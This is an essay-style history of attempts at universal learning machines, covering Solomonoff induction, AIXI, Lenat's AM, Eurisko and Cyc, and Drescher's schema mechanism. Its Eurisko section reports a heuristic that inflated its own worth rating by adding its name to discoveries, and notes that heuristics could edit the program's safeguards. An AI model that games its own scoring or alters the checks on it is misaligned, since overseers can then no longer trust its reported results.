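The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out a universal learner. In the version for learning, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, all learners do equally well on cases they have not seen, averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Suppose a learner has to work out a function of two bits and sees that (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) give 0, 1 and 1. The function could be OR, which gives 1 for (1,1), or exclusive-or, which gives 0. If both are equally likely, no learner can do better than guess.

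Supporters of universal prediction reply that real-world problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Drawing a sequence uniformly is the same as tossing a coin for each bit, and almost all sequences produced this way have no pattern. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than ten bits shorter than an n-bit sequence, so fewer than one such sequence in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. A learner that fails to predict the others has missed no pattern it could have learnt.

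The reply refutes the claim that general learning is impossible, but it still requires the learner to assume something about the world. Solomonoff's assumption is that short programs are more likely than long ones. According to Özkural, the theorem led neural network researchers to assume much more, by designing networks around what they knew of a domain such as vision. He compares this to innate knowledge and says theorists of general intelligence dispute the need for it.

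### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine it is written for. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator program, so changing machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, as *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* points out. A translator of 1,000 bits would add at most 347 to the error bound. But someone could design a machine on which every useful program is enormously long. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Jan Leike and Hutter for the result that a poor enough choice of machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

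A predictor with a bad reference machine eventually recovers because it is shown the right answer after every guess, but AIXI may never recover. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to worlds with a trap. These worlds behave normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, such as sitting still. If it ever does anything else, it receives no further reward.

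Suppose that sitting still earns 0.1 a step and exploring would earn 1, but the agent starts out 95% sure that exploring leads to a trap where it would earn nothing. It expects exploring to earn 0.05 a step, so it sits still. While it does, the trap worlds and the real one produce the same observations, so the agent never learns that it was wrong, however long it runs. Leike and Hutter show that a suitable machine can lock AIXI into almost any computable policy this way, provided the policy is expected to earn at least a little reward.

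Perhaps nobody would choose such a machine, and ordinary programming languages do have fairly short translators between them, but ruling out bad machines takes human judgment because there is no agreed definition of a natural one. In his lecture, Solomonoff called it a "half truth" that one universal distribution serves for all problems, because for most of them the errors would shrink very slowly. He recommended adding functions suited to each field to the machine's instructions and considered this dependence on prior knowledge a necessary feature, so he did not hold the light-engineering claim. He said people are born with fairly good knowledge of the world they will live in.

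### Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on length and running time, and trained the networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. The penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct symbol. A network minimises its average penalty by giving each possible next symbol the probability that it follows the symbols so far, across the outputs of all the programs. Because the programs are random, these predictions match those of Solomonoff's weighted mixture, apart from the limits. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has already read.

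Larger networks predicted better, and large Transformers, the design behind current language models, carried over some of what they had learnt to other tasks. The clearest test used sequences generated by random context trees, because the best possible predictor for these can be computed. The largest networks matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. No such comparison is possible for the universal data. The proof that training leads to Solomonoff's predictor assumes unlimited data and a network able to represent and find the solution, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic. They also had to engineer the data by choosing programs from a non-uniform distribution, which made interesting ones 137 times as common in their programming language.

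Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how much of the guarantee holds when training is imperfect. Let η be the network's excess penalty, in bits, over the ideal mixture. The extra prediction error, averaged over sources in proportion to their training weights, is at most a constant times η. But for a particular source of complexity K, it can be as large as a constant times η × 2ᴷ. If η is 0.001 and K is 20, η × 2ᴷ is about 1,050, whereas the ideal predictor's own error would be on the order of 20.

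The reason is that a rare failure adds little to the average penalty. Suppose an opening occurs in one training sequence in a million, and the network gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next 1,000 bits. This adds at most 0.001 bits to the average penalty, so correcting it would barely improve the average. But in a source that always begins with that opening, all 1,000 predictions are useless. Li and Teng prove that such predictors exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. They suggest the result helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks and badly in rare situations.

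If each source is at most C times as common in use as in training, the error bound grows roughly as log C + Cη. Li and Teng take this as a reason to add examples of important tasks that the training data underrepresent, including artificial ones, though someone then has to decide which tasks are important.

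## AM, Eurisko and Cyc: from machine discovery to knowledge entered by hand

Solomonoff's method weighs every possible program but offers no practical way to find the useful ones. In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, tried a much narrower search. His program AM started with short definitions from set theory, made small changes to them, and used rules of thumb he had written to decide which results to pursue. In about an hour of computing it got from sets to prime numbers, and then it stopped making discoveries. Lenat built his next program, Eurisko, to learn its own rules of thumb. In 1984 he took the opposite approach and founded Cyc, a project to type in common sense by hand until a machine knew enough to learn by reading.

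### How AM worked

Lenat's thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that began with 115 concepts, such as union, equality and deleting an element from a set. It had no numbers and no notion of proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on, and most slots started empty. The definition was a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept.

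AM also had 242 heuristics, or rules of thumb, which could fill in a slot, create a new concept or propose a task. One was to consider generalising a concept if AM found very few examples of it. Another was to look at the inputs that give a function's most extreme results, if those results can be ranked.

AM kept an agenda of proposed tasks, with the reasons for each. It always took the task with the best reasons, and the quality of those reasons also determined how long it could spend on the task before moving on. Tasks related to the last one got a bonus, because without it AM hopped between topics, which most people watching disliked.

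Nobody supplied AM with data from outside. It produced its own by running its definitions and looking for regularities in the results.

AM made new definitions by editing old ones. For example, its test for sets of sets checked that x is a set and that every element of x is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for lists of lists. AM treated the edited test as the definition of a new concept, then looked for examples to see whether the concept was any good. It could also chain two operations together, reverse an operation, or give an operation the same input twice, which turns multiplication into squaring.

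### From sets to prime numbers

The route to primes began when AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. It therefore weakened equality, which produced the relation "has the same size as", and from this it got the natural numbers. It defined multiplication in four different ways, and when these turned out to agree, it gave multiplication a high worth. Another heuristic recommended looking at the inverse of any interesting function, and this led to the divisors of a number. AM then looked for extreme cases:

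| Task | What AM found |
|---|---|
| Find the divisors of some numbers | 26 examples, such as 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the number 6 |
| Find numbers with no divisors | none |
| Find numbers with one divisor | only 1 |
| Find numbers with two divisors | 24 examples, such as 13 |
| Find numbers with three divisors | 11 examples, such as 49, all of them perfect squares |
| Take the square roots of numbers with three divisors | every root has exactly two divisors |

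The last result made AM raise the worth of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, on a scale up to 1,000. The user then told AM to call them primes. AM could not prove the pattern, but it holds because a number with exactly three divisors must be the square of a prime p, with divisors 1, p and p².

Next, AM listed all the ways of writing each number as a product. It noticed that exactly one of them used only primes, found that 0 and 1 were exceptions, and limited the conjecture to numbers above 1. This is the unique factorisation theorem. The same steps with addition in place of multiplication gave Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM expected the first conjecture to be useful and the second to be useless, as most mathematicians would. (The user supplied both names, so the log reads as if AM knew more than it did.)

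Lenat's own list of AM's tasks shows that the user helped it in its best run, although he writes that it had no help. On the way to primes, AM defined divisors, square roots and the inverse of multiplication, but its procedures for calculating them were slow. Each time, it prompted the user for a better procedure and got one.

### Where AM ran dry

AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat judged about 130 of them acceptable, including some two dozen that were significant, and called the other sixty or seventy "real losers". These included the set of even primes and an operation that tests whether two things are equal and inserts the answer, true or false, into a set. AM also combined the chaining operation with itself until it had an operation that needed five others as input.

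Two of AM's ideas were new to Lenat. One concerned numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. Lenat thought they were a waste of time, but AM factored them into primes and found a regularity. He then developed a small theory about them, and later learnt that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. The other idea, which came up when Lenat gave AM some geometry, applied Goldbach's conjecture to angles. Any angle up to 180 degrees can be matched to within one degree by adding two angles that each measure 0, 1 or a prime number of degrees.

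AM's progress in number theory stopped soon after the program reached prime numbers. It never mastered remainders, the relation "greater than" or greatest common divisors. It defined exponentiation, but stopped exploring it after finding no obvious properties. The runs ended when the computer ran out of memory, but the quality of AM's work had already fallen.

Lenat's explanation in 1976 was that AM could make new concepts but could not make good heuristics for them. He had written its heuristics from experience of what works in mathematics, and AM had no such experience of the concepts it had just invented. The heuristics were still fairly general. When he added definitions of points, lines, angles and triangles, but no new heuristics, AM arrived at congruent and similar triangles. He counted that as one step up from where it started, compared with two steps in the original runs, first to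 numbers and then to primes.

### The dispute over the credit

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticized the program in a paper also called *AM*. They argued that it illustrated a bad habit in AI research, in which people built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas that made them work, and so left others nothing firm to build on. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Lenat accepted many of the detailed complaints and admitted that his account had been sloppy in places.

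AM discovered numbers using an operation called Canonize, which was one of its starting concepts and had its own heuristics. Canonize takes a loose and a strict test of sameness and looks for a standard form such that two things pass the loose test exactly when their standard forms pass the strict one. If the loose test is "has the same size as" and the strict one is equality, a suitable standard form is a collection of identical marks, one for each element, which is a number written as a tally. AM did work out that this was worth trying on sets of equal size, but someone who didn't already know how to get numbers out of sets might never have thought of giving it the operation.

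*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983) instead attributed AM's success to the close relationship between Lisp and mathematics. A longer version appeared in 1984 alongside the critique. As Lenat explains the idea in *EURISKO*, AM was really exploring small Lisp programs, many of which happened to define useful mathematical concepts. Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, so common mathematical ideas have short definitions in it, and a small edit to one short, useful definition has a good chance of producing another. Lenat wrote that this made it look "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

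Friedberg's computer had also edited programs, but its edits almost never helped. AM's often did, because each changed a meaningful piece of a definition two or three lines long. As AM continued, its definitions grew to half a page and the same kinds of edit stopped working. In Solomonoff's terms, Lisp was a reference machine on which the answers Lenat hoped for were short programs.

If AM stopped for lack of heuristics, a program that could learn heuristics should be able to keep going. If it stopped because its concepts had become too long to edit, a person or program would have to invent a new language for them. Eurisko tested these explanations because it tried to learn heuristics, a subject for which Lisp has no special advantage.

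### Learning to learn

In Eurisko, which Lenat conceived in 1976, each heuristic was itself a concept with slots, so heuristics could examine and edit other heuristics just as they could sets or numbers. He had assumed that AM's methods would carry over directly. "Time after time, the results were terrible," Lenat recalls. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, some of them more than a page of Lisp long, and an edit to code that long nearly always ruined it.

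The remedy took years and came mostly from people. Lenat and his colleagues looked for code that many heuristics had in common and gave it a slot of its own. For example, many rules printed something just before they finished, so printing at the end became a slot. Eventually dozens of specialised slots replaced IF and THEN, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. After this, edits often produced useful rules again. Eurisko also learnt to propose new slots, about one for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat had hoped that it would also improve the code that controlled it, but its changes to that code always introduced bugs.

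For example, a Eurisko heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic prompted Eurisko to generalise it. Eurisko replaced an AND with an OR in H12's preliminary test of whether it applied. The new version passed that test more often but was useful no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, stayed in the program permanently.

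In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand in about 500 hours. About 200 of these proved interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful kinds of slot. But it found no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that so many great minds had explored elementary mathematics that little was left that was easy to find, or that the traditional way he had organised the concepts was too rigid.

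These results favour the explanation from language. Eurisko could not learn heuristics until people had designed a form in which small edits made sense. (Minsky later gave a similar reason for the way such programs stall, that they fail to develop good new ways of representing what they know.)

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's most famous success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in the Traveller series. Each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. The battles need little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually wins. A ship has about 50 parameters with around ten possible values each, and a fleet can have up to 100 different ships, so there are far too many combinations to try all of them.

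People first typed in 146 concepts covering the weapons, the kinds of damage, the rules of the game and how to simulate a battle. Lenat also supplied a respectable starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko changed the fleet and simulated a battle between the old and new versions. It then turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules, which guided further changes. The work took about 1,300 hours on a personal Lisp machine. Each morning Lenat deleted the heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked.

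Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missile weapons. Nearly all its opponents had about twenty big ships, much like Lenat's starting fleet. In a typical first exchange, the enemy sank 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost five of its own, which left 81 against 15. The enemy's odds worsened each round, and several opponents resigned early.

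Eurisko found one unusual ship by accident. In a simulated battle, the last survivor of a bad fleet was a tiny lifeboat that the enemy could not hit. Eurisko made a rule of including such a ship, and then found a design that could destroy one in case an opponent had the same idea. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, it could send the fast little ship to the front while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, and could repeat this as often as necessary. The opponent surrendered without firing.

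The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a different fleet, in which most of the ships were fast and had no armour. Many of its old design rules were now useless, but some general ones still helped, such as the rule that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it.

Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised the value of some of them and removed mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of time. Nobody ran Eurisko without this daily correction to see how far it would get. Some human players were moving toward similar designs. According to Lenat, a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*,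 a draft of rule changes, notes that "Rocks" had won the first year's tournaments and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile.

Eurisko mostly learnt about the game's loopholes. For instance, when a ship's crew took a hit, the rules cut its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense helped, because it started with few assumptions about what a fleet should look like. It could also simulate as many battles as it had time for, at no risk. Few subjects outside games and mathematics allow ideas to be tested so easily and exactly.

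### Heuristics that gamed the score

Eurisko gave each heuristic a worth rating, meant to reflect how much the heuristic had contributed. One of the first heuristics it made, H59, quickly reached almost the maximum of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what was so good about it. They watched it run and found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

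H59 achieved the objective, a high worth, without discovering anything. This was also a failure of credit assignment, but a different kind from Friedberg's. His Learner spread credit over instructions that had done nothing, while Eurisko let a rule write itself into the record used to calculate credit. Safeguards were hard to add because the heuristics could edit any part of the program, including the safeguards. Lenat's solution was a small core of code that people could change but Eurisko could not.

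Another heuristic was to delete every heuristic that the machine had made. Eurisko happened to delete that heuristic early on by applying it to itself, which ended the problem.

### Why Lenat turned to knowledge

Eurisko needed hand-written concepts for every new field, and it did poorly where it had few. For example, it tried to learn about its users, and would guess that someone who typed ahead while it was starting up was impatient and had used other computers. It learnt only the simplest things about them, which did not surprise Lenat, because the program had no deep model of how people behave at a computer.

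Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, turned this into a general argument in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They argued that learning takes place at the edge of what one already knows. A new fact is easy to take in when it differs only a little from familiar ones, and a good analogy requires a known case for comparison. A system that knows almost nothing has little to relate new facts to, so in their view it learns slowly, however clever its learning method. They concluded that people should first enter a large amount of knowledge by hand.

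Lenat accepted Turing's hope of a snowball effect but denied that it could start from a small amount of knowledge. His argument explains why AM and Eurisko stalled, but it doesn't show that people have to type in the missing knowledge. Infants also start without knowing that shops sell things, and they learn it from experience. Lenat would have had to show that no machine could do the same in a reasonable time, and two stalled programs are weak evidence for that.

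### Cyc's plan and its cost

Cyc began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. In the mid-1990s Lenat's company, Cycorp, took it over. The plan had three stages:

1. People write down a broad base of common knowledge in a logical language.
2. Once the system knows enough, it learns faster by reading than people can type. Lenat expected this crossover in about the mid-1990s.
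3. When it has learnt what people know, it goes on by doing research, as AM had tried to do.

The first stage concentrated on facts that encyclopaedias omit because every reader knows them, such as that trees are usually outdoors and that people stop buying things once they die. A reader needs several such facts to see the problem when a story mentions ice cream left in a hot car. Cyc's staff, known as ontologists, wrote each fact as an assertion from which the program could draw conclusions. They soon found that they could not keep a single body of knowledge consistent, because it had to include both that vampires do not exist and that Dracula is a vampire. They therefore divided the assertions into contexts, such as the real world and a particular novel. Drawing conclusions with one general method was also too slow, so the team eventually added more than a thousand procedures for particular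 kinds of reasoning.

In the early 2000s, press reports put Cyc at about 1.4 million assertions, after 600 person-years of work and $60 million. Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, puts the final size at about 30 million assertions, after 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is two thirds of the 3,000 person-years Turing had allowed for writing the whole imitation game program by hand. The number of assertions is a poor measure of progress, however, because a city's population counts as much as a principle about cause and effect. On these figures, the staff added about 2,300 assertions per person-year in the first period and about 20,000 per person-year afterwards, probably because better tools let them import facts in bulk.

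The crossover did not come in the 1990s. In *Searching for Common Sense* (2005), Cynthia Matuszek, Michael Witbrock and colleagues at Cycorp wrote that Cyc now had enough common sense to start adding to its own knowledge. Cyc would find a gap, such as who founded an organisation, search the web for the answer, translate what it found into logic and check that against its existing knowledge. The results were preliminary, and people still had to review the new facts. Cyc never progressed to learning by reading without human help. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cycorp made its living by adapting Cyc for particular customers.

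### Two readings of Cyc

Liu concludes that Cyc failed as a route to general intelligence. It had four decades, a stable leader and enough money, and Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that did not come. Meanwhile, systems that learnt from text acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge that nobody had entered as assertions. Nobody had ever said how to measure the threshold at which learning takes off, so a defender could claim after any number of assertions that Cyc was still below it. And Cycorp had already claimed in a 2005 paper that the core was sufficient.

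Others think that Cyc never had a fair test. Most of it was proprietary, and Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), knew of no published systematic evaluation of what it could do. That makes it hard to tell whether its knowledge was poor, its reasoning was too slow or it was merely hard for outsiders to use. But the lack of tests doesn't count in Cyc's favour, since Cycorp could have arranged them at any time.

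Cyc did prove useful in narrower work. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic used it to find groups of patients for medical studies. A doctor typed a question in English, Cyc proposed logical fragments that matched parts of it, and the doctor chose among them to build a precise query for the hospital's database. Cyc used its general knowledge to discard combinations that made no sense, such as an operation on a patient who had already died. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with large language models, which produce fluent text that can be false, so that Cyc could check the models' answers by explicit reasoning.

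Cyc's failure to start learning quickly is evidence against writing down common sense by hand as a way to AGI, and so supports the claim that AGI requires learning. It is weaker evidence that a learner can do without prior knowledge. Cyc's builders never found out whether a system with enough of the right knowledge would learn quickly, because they could not say how much was enough and the form they had chosen for the knowledge made it hard for Cyc to take in ordinary text.

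## Drescher's schema mechanism and Minsky's case against baby machines

Lenat concluded that a machine has to know a great deal before it can learn quickly, but Gary Drescher, a doctoral student at MIT, tried starting with almost nothing. He followed the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that infants learn about the world by acting on it and only gradually come to understand that hidden objects still exist. *Made-up minds* (Drescher, 1989), a thesis supervised by Papert, with a book version in 1991, presented a program called the schema mechanism that was meant to repeat the early steps of this development. The program learnt how a simulated hand and eye work, and according to Drescher it also arrived at a simple idea of lasting objects before its memory filled up. Minsky later listed it among the baby machines that had stopped extending themselves.

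### The simulated infant

The program controls a robot on a seven-by-seven grid. The robot's body stays in place, its one hand can reach nine cells, and its gaze covers 25 cells at a time. The grid contains two objects, one within reach. Every 200 steps or so, each object moves to the next of its four usual places.

At each step the robot performs one of ten actions. It can move its hand one cell in any of four directions, shift its gaze in the same four directions, close its hand or open it. It senses the world through 141 on-off signals, which Drescher called items:

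| What the items report | Number |
|---|---|
| Position of the hand | 9 |
| Direction of the gaze | 9 |
| Whether each cell in view contains something | 25 |
| Visual details in the five central cells | 80 |
| Touch on each side of the hand and the body | 8 |
| Texture and taste | 8 |
| Hand closed, hand holding something | 2 |

The program starts with no information about what the items mean or which of them belong together.

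The schema mechanism stores what it learns as schemas. A schema has a context, an action and a result, and it predicts that the result will follow if the robot performs the action when the context holds. It is not an instruction to perform the action. Each schema has a reliability score, which records how often its prediction comes true. The mechanism starts with ten schemas, one for each action, with no context and no result.

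### Learning to grasp

*A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (Ramstad, 1993) describes how schemas grow and reports on a simplified version of Drescher's program, which Ramstad built from Drescher's accounts. Schemas grow by a method Drescher called marginal attribution, which looks first for results that an action tends to produce, then for the conditions that make a result reliable.

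Take the action of closing the hand. Most attempts catch nothing, so "holding something" rarely follows. But no other action ever switches that item on. The program compares how often an item switches on after the action with how often it does so after other actions, so even a rare result stands out. It therefore creates a second schema, and later a third:

| Context | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
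| none | close hand | none |
| none | close hand | holding something |
| object touching the left of the hand | close hand | holding something |

The hand's fingers are on its left side, so the third schema is much more reliable than the second.

The program finds that context by keeping a counter for every item. In Ramstad's version, the program alternates between trials in which the item was on before the action and trials in which it was off. A success with the item on adds 2 to the counter, a success with the item off subtracts 3, and a failure changes nothing. If an item makes no difference, its counter stays near zero. If the hand succeeds only when an object is touching its left side, the counter for that contact reaches its maximum of 15 after eight successes, and the program adds the item to the context. Because the trials alternate, eight successes take at least fifteen trials.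 The program can then look for further conditions to add to the new schema.

This search takes far less work than testing every possible context. Each of the 141 items could be on, off or irrelevant, which gives about 10⁶⁷ possible contexts for a single action and result, but the program only has to track 141 counters. Friedberg's Learner also kept success counts, but it gave credit to instructions that might have done nothing. In Drescher's program, each count concerns one definite result and compares cases with and without the item.

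Like Friedberg's counts, though, the method can miss a result that depends on the exclusive-or of two items, because neither item makes a difference on its own.

### Concepts for things out of sight

When the robot looks away from an object, all 141 items may have the same values whether or not the object is still there, so no combination of them can represent "there is an object over there, out of view". Drescher's program handles this by creating new items, which he called synthetic items.

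It first needs actions that cover more than one step. Once it has reliable schemas for single shifts of gaze, it can chain them into an action such as "turn the gaze to this direction from wherever it is now". Ramstad calls these goal-directed actions.

A schema might predict that turning the gaze in a certain direction will bring a certain visual detail into view. The schema is unreliable, because the object with that detail is in the right place only about a quarter of the time. But the object moves only once in 200 steps on average, so if the robot saw it there ten steps ago, the chance that it is still there is about 95%. The program keeps a separate statistic for how often a schema succeeds when its last attempt succeeded. If this rate is high but the schema's overall reliability is low, the program creates a synthetic item that means "this schema would succeed if tried now".

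The program then has to work out whether the new item is on. It turns the item on when the original schema succeeds and off when that schema fails. Other reliable schemas can also change the item's state, if they predict it or show that the original schema would succeed. Without fresh evidence, the item keeps its state for as long as that state has usually lasted, and then becomes "unknown". It can appear in the contexts and results of other schemas, like an item from the senses.

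In Drescher's run, as Ramstad summarises it, some synthetic items came to represent something touchable at a particular place, and others something visible there. The program then linked the two kinds. If the item for a touchable object was on, a schema predicted that looking at that place would bring the object into view, and other schemas made the reverse prediction. Together, these schemas come close to the idea of an object that persists and can be both seen and touched.

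### How far it got

Drescher ran the program for about a day on a Connection Machine CM-2, a parallel computer, using more than 4,000 of its processors. The program never deletes a schema, and each run ended when memory was full, at about 3,600 schemas in the run described in Drescher's thesis and about 7,400 in the one in his book.

Ramstad wanted to know whether the results came from Drescher's ideas or from unreported details of his program. He wrote a new version for an ordinary workstation and ran it twenty times with different random numbers, allowing up to 3,600 schemas and 10,000 steps. Only two runs lasted the full 10,000 steps. The other eighteen ran out of space for schemas or for combinations of items, all after step 7,000.

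He sorted Drescher's findings into 22 kinds and could test twelve of them. His runs reproduced eleven. Eighteen of the twenty runs learnt that the hand can pick up an object touching its left side. On average, the runs learnt about 80% of the ways in which the hand and the gaze can move. Nine runs also learnt that the hand is more likely to end up closed if it was open beforehand. This makes sense because a closed hand opens by itself after three steps, so trying to close it again may come just before it opens.

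Ramstad did not fully implement goal-directed actions, so he could not test the other ten kinds of finding, including everything about objects out of sight. His runs are good evidence for marginal attribution, but the most striking result still depends on Drescher's own runs. Ramstad also points out that Drescher listed the schemas his program had built without measuring how well it could use them to reach a goal.

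The robot produced its own data by acting, so nobody chose or labelled it. But people had already done a lot of the work of perception for the robot. It received a clean signal for each position of its hand and a picture in which every object filled exactly one cell, and an infant receives neither.

The form of the schemas also limited what the program could learn. When the gaze moves left, everything in view shifts one cell to the right. A person can state this as one rule, but a schema can refer only to particular cells, so the program needs 20 schemas for each direction, or 80 in all. The program found 55 of them in Drescher's run and about 41 on average in Ramstad's runs. With a field of view of 100 by 100 cells, it would need 39,600. More memory would have let the program learn more schemas of this kind, but it had no way to replace them with the general rule.

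### Minsky's claim and his examples

In *Common Sense*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky (2005) calls the baby machine an old and popular dream. He says several projects had pursued it, and each "made progress at first but eventually stopped extending itself". He suspects this usually happened because the programs failed to develop good new ways to represent knowledge.

A note lists the work he had in mind: Drescher's book, Lenat's AM, Kenneth Haase's thesis, which also discusses AM, a 1964 Lisp program by Pivar and Finkelstein, and papers by Solomonoff. It adds that this line of work led to genetic programming, in which programs evolve by mutation and selection.

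These examples are a weak basis for a claim about every such system. AM fits best, because its work got worse before it ran out of memory, but Lenat had given it far more knowledge than a baby has. Solomonoff's theory of 1964 describes a predictor that no computer can run exactly, so it never made early progress and then stalled. Drescher's program stopped because it had filled its memory, and Ramstad suggested a longer run on a bigger machine as a next step. Minsky does not say how long any of the programs ran or how he could tell that they had nothing more to learn. The examples support a narrower claim, that by 2005 no program of this kind had grown from simple beginnings to anything like general intelligence.

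### The failure to invent representations

Minsky's main reason applies to Drescher's program, but only on a strict reading. Synthetic items are new concepts that the program could not have defined by combining its senses. But they are still on-off items that fit into the same three-part schemas. In Minsky's terms, the program acquired new knowledge but never invented a new kind of representation, such as a map with coordinates or a rule that holds for any cell.

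An underlying cause of the memory problem was that the program could not express one rule for all cells. With such a rule, it would have needed far fewer schemas. The form of representation had also limited AM and Eurisko.

Minsky thought that even if a machine found a better representation, it might not keep it. The machine would need time to learn to use the new representation well, and until then it would do worse than it had with the old one.

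But two or three programs that could not invent representations do not show that no learner can. Backpropagation already trained hidden units to respond to combinations of inputs that no programmer had specified. Those units store knowledge as numbers, which Minsky did not consider good enough.

### Rules that pile up

Minsky says a machine can easily learn simple if-then rules, but if it learns them recklessly, it will fill up with irrelevant ones and get worse. It needs good credit assignment to learn the right things from its experience.

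Drescher's program added a schema only when the statistics supported it, but it kept every schema it made, including those that better versions had replaced. The largest group in Ramstad's count described how visual details shift with the gaze, and roughly 30% of these schemas were unreliable. Some of the unreliable ones were steps toward better schemas, so the program could not simply have avoided creating them.

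The extra schemas did not make the reliable ones less accurate, so this is not quite the decline that Minsky described. But the time needed for each step grew in proportion to the number of schemas, and most of Ramstad's runs ended because storage was full. Deleting schemas that better ones had replaced would have helped, so this is a design problem rather than a reason to give up on baby machines.

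### Three ways in which success gets in the way

Minsky gives three more reasons why learning systems taper off, and they apply to anything that improves step by step.

The Optimization Paradox is that the better a system already works, the more likely any change is to make it worse. Suppose a machine has 100 independent switches, 50 of them set wrongly. It flips one at random and keeps the change only if it helps. At first, half of all flips help, but when one wrong switch is left, only one flip in a hundred does. Still, the machine needs only about 450 flips on average to get every switch right, so the paradox slows it down but does not stop it. The machine would get stuck if no single flip helped, even though flipping two switches together would.

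The Investment Principle is that the better a method works, the more a system relies on it and the less it develops alternatives. For example, an old method might succeed 80% of the time, while a new one starts at 50%, improves steadily to 80% over 300 uses, and eventually reaches 95%. A machine that always picks the method with the best record will never discover this, because practising the new method would produce about 45 extra failures before it matched the old one. This is a danger for a learner that pursues only immediate success. But Drescher's program alternated between pursuing goals and experimenting with new schemas, and Ramstad's chose its actions at random, so the principle does not explain why either program stopped.

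The Parallel Processing Paradox is that the more the parts of a system interact, the more likely a change is to have serious side effects. For example, every change Eurisko made to its own control code introduced bugs. Schemas, by contrast, hardly interact, and adding one doesn't change the predictions of the others. The parts of a neural network interact far more, since many tasks depend on the same weights. Backpropagation takes these interactions into account when it corrects an error, but only for the examples it is training on, so a network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one.

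Minsky's three paradoxes also apply to systems that don't start from scratch. Programmers who improve a large system by hand face the same problems, and so does evolution, which according to Minsky acts far more by rejecting bad changes than by selecting good ones. His remedy is to divide a system into parts with few connections between them, like the organs of a body, so that each can change without disrupting the rest. Designers could build such a structure into a learning machine from the start, so the paradoxes are better arguments for building in some structure than for giving up on learning.

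### What he rejected

Minsky rejected only those baby machines that start "from scratch", because he thought it clear that a human baby is born with intricate ways to learn and to construct new ways of thinking. He suggested that anyone who disagreed try teaching a kitten to read and write, do calculus or dress itself.

The kitten example shows that experience is not enough for every learner, but leaves open what else the child has. It might be many specialised ways to represent knowledge, as Minsky believed, or a more powerful general way of learning. It is also not obvious which machines start from scratch, since both AM and Drescher's program began with a good deal of built-in structure.

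### Many methods under reflective control

Minsky's alternative is to use many methods instead of one. In *Resourcefulness*, another draft chapter, Minsky (2005) argues that someone who understands a thing in only one way hardly understands it at all, because they have nothing to fall back on when that way fails. One of his examples is judging distance. People use an object's familiar size, the way nearer things cover farther ones, haze, texture, the focus of the eye, the difference between the two eyes' images, apparent motion and memory. Each of these fails in some conditions (focus works only for things close by, and haze is often absent), but they seldom all fail together.

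Having many methods helps only if a person can switch between them quickly. Minsky proposed that the mind links matching parts of different descriptions, in a structure he called a panalogy. For example, if Charles gives Joan a book, one description covers the book's movement from his hand to hers, another covers her gaining permission to use it, and a third covers his motives. The descriptions are linked where they refer to Charles, Joan and the book, so a person who gets stuck with one can switch to another without starting again.

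In April 2002 Minsky, the MIT doctoral student Push Singh and the philosopher Aaron Sloman met with other researchers in the Virgin Islands to discuss how to build such a system. Minsky, Singh and Sloman published the resulting plan in 2004. Minsky's design has six levels. The lowest reacts to events, the next plans, and the levels above monitor this thinking and evaluate it against the system's model of itself and its ideals. Parts called critics detect when a way of thinking has failed and suggest another.

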